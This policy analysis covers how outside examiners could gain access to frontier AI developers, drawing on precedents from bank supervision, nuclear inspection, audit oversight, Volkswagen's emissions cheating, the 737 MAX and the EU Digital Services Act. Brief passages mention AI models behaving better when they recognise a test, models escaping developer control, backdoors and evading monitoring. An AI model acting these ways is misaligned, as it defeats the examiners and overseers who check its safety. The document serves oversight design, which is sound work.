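The likely discount also limits what an insurer can ask for. Suppose a developer buys $100 million of cover, and the insurer thinks it has a 2% chance each year of having to pay the full amount. The premium must be at least $2 million. If the insurer concluded from a good audit that the risk was only 1%, it could cut the premium by $1 million. That would pay for a limited AAL-1 audit, which Brundage and colleagues put at $300,000 to $600,000, but would barely cover the cheapest AAL-2 audit.

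Insurance is least useful for the disasters that most worry frontier evaluators. An insurer with a $100 million limit loses the same amount whether an accident causes $100 million or $10 billion of damage, so it has little reason to investigate how far the damage could exceed its limit. It also has few past disasters to base prices on. A government could require large developers to carry more cover, which would raise the limit and give insurers more reason to investigate, but that would be a mandate rather than an incentive, and insurers might decline to sell the policies.

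Insurance looks more promising for hiring and credit tools. Employers and banks can face many similar claims, which gives insurers data to learn from, and fairness tests are cheap. But insurers only care about harms that lead to successful claims. An applicant who never learns that software rejected her will not sue, so the insurer has no reason to look for cases like hers.

### API credits and public computing

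Researchers with permission to test a model may still be unable to afford it. The cost depends heavily on the type of test. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a bias test using 10,000 job applications of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100, while 1,000 runs of an agent that uses 3 million tokens per run would cost $15,000. Credits therefore matter much more for research on agents than for most bias tests. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed about $400,000 worth of credits.

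Free research credits often cost a developer less than their face value, because serving the extra queries costs less than the price customers pay. The developer also gets research on its products. It can usually choose who receives the credits, monitor how recipients use them and decline to renew them, so a researcher who has spent years building experiments around its model has a reason not to upset the company. A public agency could weaken this influence by buying queries at the normal price and distributing them to researchers itself.

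Public computing clusters address a different problem, researchers' lack of computing resources. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot under the National Science Foundation in January 2024 to give American researchers computing power, data and models. In 2023, a federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version, or about $430 million a year. California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage and still needs money beyond the proposed surcharge on audit fees to build a cluster.

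A researcher with time on such a cluster can download a model whose weights are public and, without asking anyone's permission, inspect its parameters, record its activations, fine-tune it and search it for backdoors. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

The same cluster would not give the researcher access to a closed model's weights, which are on the developer's servers. If the terms of service allowed it, the researcher could send the model millions of questions and train an imitation on the answers. But the imitation would have different weights and activations. It would also be unlikely to reproduce a backdoor, because the researcher's questions would have to include the secret trigger by chance.

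The NAIRR pilot shows that public programmes still depend on developers for access to closed models. OpenAI pledged the pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on subjects including AI safety. At the hypothetical price above, the full amount would pay for fewer than 70 of the thousand-run agent tests. The credits provided only black-box access, so researchers could not use them to examine the model's internals.

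Examiners can still use public compute to develop methods on open models, train people and analyse records that a developer has agreed to release. If a legislature later required developers to supply weights to a secure government facility, the hardware would be ready. Until then, spending on clusters is useful alongside access but a poor substitute for it.

### Who pays the examiner

An examiner can depend on a developer for fees, future access or free products. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said they must be careful because they want companies to let them back in. She asked what they were leaving unsaid to protect their access and contracts.

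An examiner that doesn't charge developers can still depend on them. METR is funded by donations, so a harsh report doesn't cost it a fee. But it relies on developers' goodwill for the free products and early access it has disclosed, and a developer can punish it by not inviting it again.

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares examiners that charge fees to bond rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond sellers paid the agencies and could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay into a common pool that would fund examiners, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

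Suppose ten developers each put $3 million a year into a pool, and an independent board uses the $30 million to hire examiners and assign them. An examiner who writes a damning report about one developer is still paid by the pool and can still get work the following year. This helps only if the developers can't choose the board or stop paying when they dislike a report. Otherwise, they collectively have the same influence as before. A compulsory levy would be safer than voluntary contributions.

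California's laws are less strict and let an independent verification organisation (IVO) charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This prevents the company from paying a bonus for a favourable report, but the IVO could still be influenced by the hope of being hired again. Only the proposal for state-assigned auditors would address that incentive.

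Anthropic published a proposal for compulsory evaluation in June 2026. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer, would see its unredacted risk report and most capable models, and would state in a published review whether the redactions were appropriate. The developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, including complaints about the developer's behaviour, except for confidential information. But the developer would "engage" the evaluator, which suggests that the developer would choose the evaluator.

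Scrutiny by other evaluators also offers some protection. Siegel-Singh argues that evaluators should share their results so that others can judge the quality of their work. If a developer gives several organisations the same access, a lenient one is easier to spot because its report will differ from the rest. Both remedies require little beyond the additional evaluations, but they work only if contracts allow evaluators to publish.

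Making examiners completely independent of developers' goodwill could have a drawback. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors can find it harder to win support for deeper changes when an organisation undergoes an assessment only because the law requires it. But an examiner can be courteous without needing the developer's permission to return. Pooled funding would end the developer's control over the examiner's income, but the developer could still refuse access unless the examiner had a legal right to it.

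## Precedents for inspectors inside regulated firms

Examiners in several other industries already have a legal right of entry. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) drew on consumer products and energy to argue that governments can build on an industry's expertise if someone independently verifies its safety claims. The five regimes below are a harder test of that condition, because each had some form of outside check and each has failed at least once.

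| Regime | Who enters | What the firm must supply | Cost of refusal | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US national banks | Government examiners | Access to all the bank's affairs, and answers under oath | If an affiliate refuses, up to $5,000 a day or the bank's right to operate | Banks |
| US nuclear plants | Government inspectors based at the site | An office, records and immediate access | Fines or loss of the licence | Plant operators |
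| US company audits | Inspectors from the audit regulator | The auditor's working papers | Loss of registration, or delisting for some foreign clients | Listed companies and brokers |
| Vehicle emissions | Government laboratories and outside testers | Test vehicles and details of emissions software | No approval, so no sales | Mainly manufacturers |
| US aircraft | Largely the manufacturer's own staff, acting for the regulator | Designs, safety analyses and test results | No approval, so no sales | The manufacturer for its staff, the public for the regulator |

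### Bank examiners and their reach

The Comptroller of the Currency heads the agency that supervises US national banks. A statute reproduced in the Federal Reserve's *Section 21. Bank Examinations* lets the Comptroller send examiners into a bank as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary. They may examine all of the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. They do not have to argue that a particular email is "reasonably necessary", as an auditor in Illinois might.

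The examiners may also look into a bank's affiliates, as far as needed to understand the affiliates' effect on the bank. If an affiliate refuses, the bank faces a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year. A large bank could easily afford that, but the bank also risks forfeiting its right to operate. If a bank admits examiners but does not act on the recommendations within 120 days, the Comptroller may take the milder step of publishing the examination report, with 90 days' notice.

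Banks pay for the examinations through compulsory assessments, which the law does not treat as government money. The agency therefore doesn't depend on Congress for its annual budget or on any one bank's goodwill. The common pool that Siegel-Singh proposed for AI examiners would work similarly if contributions were compulsory.

Examiners from the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency work on site at the largest banks all year. The agency normally replaces the head of each resident team after about five years, to reduce the risk that examiners grow too close to the bankers they supervise.

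Under section 1867 of GovInfo's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, a regulator may examine many of the services a bank outsources as if the bank were performing them on its own premises. The bank must tell the regulator about the arrangement within 30 days. The services include accounting, statistical and similar work, so the power probably covers a company that uses AI to score a bank's loan applicants. This is a good model for credit and hiring tools, because the businesses that use them often didn't build them. It would provide less access to a frontier developer, since the regulator may examine only the service the developer provides to the bank, not its unrelated training runs.

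Examiners normally keep what they learn confidential, but their files are a target for theft. In 2025 the Comptroller's office disclosed that intruders had broken into its email and read messages about banks' financial condition. Sanneh (2026) reported in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that bank regulators would limit how they send and store highly sensitive information, use alternatives such as on-site review, and tell banks within 72 hours if their data was compromised. An AI regulator could adopt all of these rules. On-site review of model weights would work only if the developer gave the examiner enough computing power to run tests there.

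### Silicon Valley Bank: access without timely action

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, although a dedicated team of Federal Reserve supervisors had been studying it closely. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term securities, which lost value as interest rates rose. Federal insurance did not fully cover most of its deposits, so customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and the bank's managers expected another $100 billion to be withdrawn the next day.

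The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* shows that supervisors had known about many of the weaknesses for more than a year. "Liquidity" here means the bank's ability to pay out cash when customers ask for it.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | The bank managed interest rate risk poorly | Issued no formal finding |
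| November 2021 | Liquidity management was weak in every area they reviewed | Issued six findings, but still thought the bank had enough cash |
| August 2022 | The board and risk managers were not up to the job | Downgraded the bank and planned an enforcement agreement |
| August and September 2022 | The bank's own stress tests showed shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days | Left their view of its liquidity risk largely unchanged |
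| October 2022 | The bank had changed its assumptions, which cut the cash it appeared to need over 30 days by about $13 billion | Planned to check the changes in 2023 |
| November 2022 | The interest rate problems persisted | Issued the first formal finding on them |

The enforcement agreement was still in draft when the bank failed. The bank also had 31 unresolved safety warnings, three times the average for its peers (Federal Reserve, 2023).

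Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting, although no written policy required either. The Federal Reserve recounts that a new team considered downgrading the bank in late 2021 but decided to wait, partly because the previous team had rated it satisfactory only a few months earlier.

In 2018 the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for its more intensive supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed that supervision of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. The Federal Reserve drew up plans and recruited staff for the new team only after the bank had crossed the threshold. An AI regulator could make the same mistake with a threshold of 10^26 operations. It would do better to assemble a team when a developer starts planning a training run of that size, so developers would have to notify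 it of such plans.

Federal Reserve staff who had not supervised the bank wrote the review. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that they had the benefit of hindsight and worked quickly, finishing in under seven weeks. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) disputed their diagnosis, arguing that supervisors had been assertive enough but had concentrated on processes and on the wrong risks. The list of 31 warnings gives this some support, since seven concerned liquidity or interest rates and 13 concerned computer systems, data or information security. But supervisors had identified serious liquidity weaknesses 16 months before the failure, so a focus on the wrong risks can't be the whole explanation.

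This bank was not unusual. The Federal Reserve cites a 2011 inspector general's study of 35 failed banks, which found that many examiners had identified the main risks but had not acted in time.

In October 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced that a single leader in each of five regions would be accountable for supervision. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) says she linked the change to Starling Advisory Group's independent review of the failure. She blamed the many committees involved in supervision, which she called "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Clearer responsibility should help, but examiners also need to know that their superiors will support them. Mint's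 *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reported that supervisors had sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman.

An AI law could give inspectors access as broad as bank examiners have and set a deadline for responding to what they find. For example, a regulator that received a serious finding might have 14 days either to order a remedy or to give the legislature written reasons for waiting. AI regulators would still have a harder job than bank supervisors. Supervisors hesitated over Silicon Valley Bank even though its own tests had measured its shortfall in dollars. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk that a model will escape its developer's control, so officials could always find grounds to ask for more evidence.

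### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) generally bases at least two inspectors at each nuclear power plant site. It began the programme in 1978 and expanded it after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The inspectors watch operations, attend meetings and read maintenance records throughout the year, so they don't depend on the operator to tell them about significant events.

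A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, requires the operator to give inspectors a rent-free office where nobody can see or overhear them, according to the text published by FindLaw. At a site with one reactor, the office must have room for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff, and the regulation suggests 250 square feet. The operator also provides heat, light and cleaning, while the NRC brings its own furniture and communication equipment.

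The regulation gives inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". They must first identify themselves and follow the plant's security and radiation rules. At a power reactor, employees and contractors may not tell others at the site that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so the operator can't use a delay at the gate to give control room staff time to prepare.

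An AI regulator could borrow this wording almost unchanged. METR's staff have something like an employee's access at Anthropic, but under a contract that Anthropic could decline to renew. For most AI inspections, a company computer account would matter more than an office. The rule could give inspectors the same access to logs, test results and internal messages as the developer's own risk staff have. It could also forbid the developer from warning a team that an inspector is reading its files.

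The NRC can fine an operator more than $300,000 a day for each violation, but its power to suspend a licence is a bigger threat. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut. American AI developers have no comparable operating licence. Illinois's filing requirement comes closest, and a developer can satisfy it without letting any inspectors in.

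Plant operators pay for nearly all of the NRC's work through fees, which have recently been around $5 million a year for each operating reactor. The NRC withholds trade secrets and security details from the public but publishes most of its inspection reports. The public therefore learns much more about nuclear plants than about banks, where regulators released the Silicon Valley Bank records only as an exception. To protect inspectors' independence, the NRC restricts their investments and generally limits them to seven years at one site.

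Permanent access did not prevent a near-disaster at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002 workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurised coolant. The corrosion had developed over several years while the NRC had inspectors at the site. In late 2001 NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of the year, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The operator had also misled the NRC about the lid's condition, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to resolve a criminal investigation.

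Resident inspectors are generalists, and the Davis-Besse case suggests that they need specialists to investigate warning signs and superiors who will act on the findings. An inspector at an AI laboratory might notice that a monitoring system had been off for a weekend but need an expert to work out what an agent did in that time.

The nuclear programme also relies on conditions that AI lacks. A reactor stays in one place, changes slowly and has a licence that sets out in detail how the operator must run it. An AI developer may train several models at once in different data centres, and there are few legal standards for judging those models. The number of inspectors should be less of an obstacle. Placing two at each of about 54 American nuclear plant sites takes about 108 people, whereas placing six at each of ten frontier developers would take 60, although qualified people are scarce.

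### Company audits and the threat to delist

The US also inspects the auditors themselves. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any accounting firm that audits a company listed in the US must register with the board. The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it has more than 100 listed clients, and at least every three years if it has 1 to 100.

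Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read the working papers, which record the evidence behind the auditor's opinion. If an auditor accepted a company's claim to hold $50 million of stock, for example, the papers should show how the auditor checked that the stock existed. The inspectors can then judge whether the evidence supports the opinion without repeating the whole audit.

A firm that refuses to cooperate with the PCAOB can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit listed companies. Compulsory fees on listed companies and brokers provide most of the board's funding. Inspection records are confidential, and private litigants generally can't obtain them from the board. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private if the firm corrects the problems within 12 months. This gives the firm a good reason to fix them quickly, but in the meantime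 investors may not know which auditors are weak.

For more than a decade, Chinese authorities kept the PCAOB from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrecy. Ordinary penalties did not change this. In 2015, the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks each paid $500,000 to settle a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) case over documents they had withheld. The firms could not give the PCAOB full access without risking punishment at home.

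Congress then put pressure on the firms' clients. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government had kept the PCAOB from inspecting its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, which exposed well over 100 listed companies to the ban.

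American and Chinese regulators signed an access agreement on 26 August 2022. It let the PCAOB choose firms and audits without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and interview the staff who did the audits. More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audits by two firms, and in December the board announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. Later that month Congress shortened the grace period from three years to two, so that any new obstruction would have consequences sooner.

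The inspections were worth having because they confirmed that investors had been relying on some poor audits. The PCAOB examined eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The sample was too small to show how common the problem was.

The order of events suggests that the delisting threat worked where fines on auditors had not. The threat may not have been the only cause, because the Chinese government also had its own reasons to keep foreign capital flowing. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of listing, but their departure also meant the PCAOB would have less reason to see their auditors' files.

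AI regulators could face a similar conflict if one country demanded weights or logs that another country forbade a developer to hand over. A fine would punish a developer that could not lawfully obey both countries, but the prospect of losing a market might persuade the developer's government to negotiate. The delisting law also gave everyone time to find a solution before the penalty took effect.

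The threat would be harder to carry out against an AI developer. Investors can sell one company's shares and buy another's, but a hospital or bank that has built its software around a model might need months to replace it. Businesses in its own country would press the regulator to back down.

The PCAOB's ordinary inspections may be easier to copy. California proposes to license organisations that assess AI developers, and officials will need a way to tell which ones do careful work. They could require every assessor to keep a file of its tests, evidence and reasoning, then examine a random sample of these files. This would work only if assessors are allowed to keep such files, and the note-taking and copying limits in Illinois could prevent that. AI assessors would also need to develop detailed standards for what a good file contains, as accountants have.

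### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Volkswagen showed that a product can pass a compulsory official test and behave quite differently in use. Carmakers must certify that a model meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs, before they can sell it in the US. The standard tests took place in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published schedule of speeds while the car's driven wheels turned on rollers.

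Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car on rollers can reach motorway speeds while its steering wheel hardly moves, which rarely happens on a road. When the software detected a test, it ran the emissions controls fully. At other times it reduced their effectiveness, and the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides (NOx).

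Outside researchers found the discrepancy without access to the software. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned West Virginia University to measure NOx emissions from three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. The limit was 0.07 grams per mile. The university published the results in May 2014.

| Car | Road emissions compared with the limit | Approximate grams of NOx per mile |
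| --- | --- | --- |
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times | 1.05 to 2.45 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times | 0.35 to 1.40 |
| BMW X5 | At or below the limit in most driving | Mostly 0.07 or less |

Both Volkswagens had passed when the researchers tested them in the California air regulator's laboratory. The third car also did well on the road, so the portable equipment was probably not at fault. The study showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause.

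Regulators needed more than a year to get Volkswagen to explain its cars' high emissions. The company blamed technical faults and recalled cars in December 2014, but further tests by California found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear that they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an adequate explanation. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used to cheat the tests. Exposing the deception required both an outside study, which cost less than $100,000, and the regulators' control over sales.

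A stronger duty to disclose software might not have prevented the fraud. American rules already required carmakers to describe any software that changed how the emissions controls worked, and Volkswagen concealed its software anyway. The reforms that followed therefore focused on making tests harder to recognise and letting more people carry them out.

In September 2015 the EPA told carmakers that it might test vehicles under any conditions drivers could reasonably be expected to meet. The EU added compulsory road tests for new car models from September 2017, although it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx to allow for measurement error and difficult conditions. Since September 2020, the EU has also required national authorities to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 registered in the previous year, so a country with 2.8 million registrations must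 check at least 70.

The same regulation lets approval authorities see a vehicle's software and algorithms, and requires manufacturers to provide data that recognised third parties need for their own tests. The European Commission can test vehicles itself and impose fines of up to €30,000 for each one that breaks the rules, so the maximum for 100,000 cars would be €3 billion.

An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test. This can happen even if nobody at the developer intended it, so searching for incriminating code is less useful. Examiners could vary their tests without notice and compare the results with the model's behaviour in real use. Access to usage logs would allow this comparison, as portable equipment did for cars.

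Independent AI testers are at a big disadvantage compared with the emissions researchers, who could take a car away, with all its software inside, and drive it wherever they liked. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, where the company can recognise a tester's account. A regulator could open ordinary customer accounts under other names, but it would also need a right to confirm that those accounts received the same model as everyone else. Emissions testers also had a legal limit and an instrument that measured the pollutant directly, whereas AI examiners often have to argue about what counts as deception before they can say how much of it they found.

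### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated checks

In aircraft certification, most of the people with access can work for the company under examination. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve each new type of American airliner, but the law allows it to delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people at Boeing did this work when the company developed the 737 MAX. Boeing paid them and chose most of them, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

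According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

The aircraft had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that could push the nose down automatically. Boeing originally intended it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 the company extended it to low speeds and increased how far it could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, so one faulty reading could set it off repeatedly.

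Important facts did not reach the FAA staff who needed them. The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the session, but the company did not tell the agency. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's pilot-training group about the expanded software, and the aircraft's manuals did not mention the software.

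Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation to settle a criminal charge over the deception.

The committee's report also cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey of employees who did delegated work. Of those who replied, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An employee who raised a problem could delay a valuable product, and the managers responsible for that product had influence over the employee's career.

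Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individuals who do delegated work, and the law penalises managers who interfere with them. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must also review new or unusual design features before delegating decisions about them.

In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume some of the work of certifying individual aircraft as they leave the factory, which the agency had earlier taken back from the company. Boeing and the FAA would issue the certificates in alternate weeks. If consistently fewer defects were reported in Boeing's weeks than in the FAA's, the agency would have a reason to investigate.

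Some delegation is probably unavoidable in AI, because developers employ many of the people who best understand their models. A regulator could accept a developer's own results for routine tests and repeat a random sample. It should keep control of testing for unfamiliar dangers, such as a new ability to evade monitoring. It should also give the developer's testers a way to report problems without going through their managers. MCAS also shows why developers should have to report late changes, such as giving an agent new tools after an examiner has tested it.

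AI regulators would start from a weaker position than the FAA. Boeing could not deliver any 737 MAX without the agency's approval, and the FAA grounded the fleet for 20 months after the second crash. Most frontier developers can release a model without regulatory approval, so a regulator that delegated the checks and later regretted it might have no approval to withdraw.

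## Precedents for compelled interfaces and data access

Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors mostly read files and watch people at work. Some laws instead require a company to open a technical channel, such as an API or a remote database, that outsiders can use without visiting. An AI examiner needs something similar to test a model. However, legislators wrote most of these laws to help patients or competitors. Only the EU's rules for online platforms exist mainly to let outsiders study the harm a company might cause.

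| Regime | Who gets access | To what | Price | Main penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers | Public and internal platform data | Free for public data | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| US health records | Patients, hospitals and the apps they choose | Patient records | Free for patients, reasonable fees for many others | Up to $1 million per violation for software developers |
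| UK and EU payment accounts | Authorised financial firms, with the customer's consent | Account data and payments | Free for basic access | Action by financial and competition regulators |
| US section 1033 | Third parties that the customer authorises | Account data | In dispute | A court has blocked federal enforcement |
| US local telephone networks | Rival telephone companies | Lines, switches and other parts | Cost plus a reasonable profit | Orders and fines from regulators |

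### A researcher's request to a platform

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law, applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) puts the number of designated services at about 25.

*DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes the two routes to platform data that Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers. Researchers apply directly to the platform for data that anyone can see, such as public posts. For internal data, a national regulator must first vet the researcher and then make the request on the researcher's behalf. Coimisiún na Meán will handle most of these requests because most of the platforms have their EU base in Ireland.

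Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a video app steers 14-year-olds towards videos about self-harm. Public posts won't show who watched what, so she asks for recommendation logs and the results of the company's experiments with its algorithm. According to the European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act*, she must show that she belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests and can keep the data secure. She must also disclose her funding and commit to publishing her results. She can ask only for data she needs to study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to public health, elections and fundamental rights.

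She can apply in Ireland or through the regulator in her own country, which makes a preliminary assessment and forwards the application. The Irish regulator then has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a "reasoned request", which specifies the data and a deadline for providing it.

The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that providing the data would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must propose another way to meet the request. A platform that refused to reveal how its algorithm weighs each signal might offer a record of what the algorithm recommended, which could be enough for this study. The regulator then has 15 days to rule on the objection. If everyone used all the time allowed, the whole process would take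 nearly five months.

A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation. Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act* adds that a platform that thinks the researcher is not entitled to any data may have to appeal under Irish broadcasting law soon after the request arrives. After granting access, the regulator must keep checking that the researcher meets the conditions, and it can end access if she does not.

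The regulator also decides how the researcher will see the data, under conditions the European Commission set in a supplementary regulation of July 2025. For sensitive records, it can require a secure processing environment, a remote workspace where the researcher can analyse the data but cannot take it away. The operator of the workspace must log who uses it and provide enough computing power for the project. Article 92 of the AI Act does not expressly require anyone to provide computing power.

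The supplementary regulation also helps researchers find out what to ask for. Van de Kerkhof (2025), in *Unpacking the EU's Digital Services Act Delegated Regulation on Data Access*, notes that platforms must publish information to support requests, including an overview of the data they hold. A similar catalogue for AI would help examiners who cannot request a log or test report because they don't know it exists.

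### Requests since October 2025

The route for researchers to access platforms' internal data opened on 29 October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DSA* (2025). By mid-2026 the Irish regulator had sent platforms no reasoned requests, and Matheson knew of one report of a rejected application. Lack of interest is unlikely to explain the absence of requests. Matheson cites survey evidence that many researchers want to use this route, and Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* reports that 116 answered a survey about their needs and the barriers they faced.

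Vetting is probably a large part of the problem. For each project, officials must judge the data's sensitivity, the platform's security concerns and how much the research would contribute to understanding systemic risk. They must also consider privacy and copyright law. Matheson expects the first request soon, but an AI examiner working three weeks before a product launch could not use a procedure like this.

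Researchers have had access rights to public data since 2023, but the social network X frustrated many of them. On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting this access and partly for violations concerning its paid "blue checkmark" and its archive of advertisements. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes this as the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The penalty was lower than expected, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025).

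*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) explains that €40 million of X's fine was for obstructing researchers. For five months after the data access duty took effect, X had no process for assessing applications and approved none. In May 2024 its acceptance rate was 4.7%. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. They would ask an applicant for more information on one point, then reject the application on another. They sometimes took more than a month to reply, but demanded answers from researchers within two weeks.

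X also steered rejected applicants towards a paid service that cost at least $5,000 a month. The Commission decided that charging for access, particularly without a dedicated alternative for researchers, unlawfully restricted research. It also decided that a platform may not reject people solely because they have no institutional affiliation or live outside the EU. It rejected X's argument that research must concern EU risks "directly and exclusively", which would have excluded a study of elections in several countries, some outside the EU. The Commission found breaches in every aspect of researcher access it examined except how long access lasted.

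The decision gave X 90 working days to fix these problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X's first proposals were inadequate, and the Commission accepted a revised set on 15 July 2026. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X promised a free API with generous limits, faster vetting and terms of service that allow eligible researchers to scrape public data (collect it automatically from web pages). Samuel doubts that the promises will last, because X may have made them only to avoid daily penalties and the Commission has disclosed little about how the new vetting will work.

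On 17 February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International, a research and advocacy group, API access to its public data without quotas until 30 June, so that the group could study risks to the Hungarian elections. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) explains that the ruling treats access as a right that researchers can enforce in the courts of the country where they are based. The group had lost an earlier case about German elections because it waited too long to sue, so researchers who want an urgent order can't spend months negotiating first.

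An API can also satisfy a researcher's request and still give a distorted picture of the platform. *Why Better Platform Data Won't Show Regulators What They Need to See* (Stravato Emes, 2026) cites studies in which research APIs left out about half of the content shown on Instagram's Explore feed and a quarter of the videos on TikTok's For You feed. Some APIs removed up to 83% of the contextual information that the platform's own website received. A researcher relying on these APIs could wrongly conclude that harmful videos were rare when the API had omitted them. Stravato Emes also points out that even complete platform data shows only what the system did, not how it affected people.

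Article 40 of the DSA now applies to at least one AI product, ChatGPT. Bruns reports that the Commission has designated it as a search engine because it includes search functions and the DSA has no category for large AI services. A researcher might therefore ask for logs that show how often ChatGPT gives voters the wrong polling date. Under the DSA's text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, regulators can also require a designated service to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. OpenAI could argue that these duties cover only the search functions. Article 40 entitles researchers to "data", so they would have difficulty using it to get the model's weights or a version without refusal training.

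### Health records, from subsidies to a ban

The United States paid hospitals and doctors to adopt digital health records before it compelled anyone to share them. In 2008 only about 9% of American hospitals had even a basic electronic record system. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act of 2009 offered money to hospitals and doctors that adopted certified software and used it in specified ways. A doctor could receive up to $44,000 through Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people, or $63,750 through Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes. From 2015 Medicare also reduced its payments to hospitals and doctors that had not met the requirements.

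The programme spent more than $35 billion, and by 2015 about 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the money with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric hospitals. Annual growth in adoption rose from 3.2 percentage points before the programme to 14.2 afterwards among eligible hospitals, and from 0.1 to 3.3 among the others. The difference suggests that the programme added about 8 points a year, so it probably caused most of the increase among eligible hospitals.

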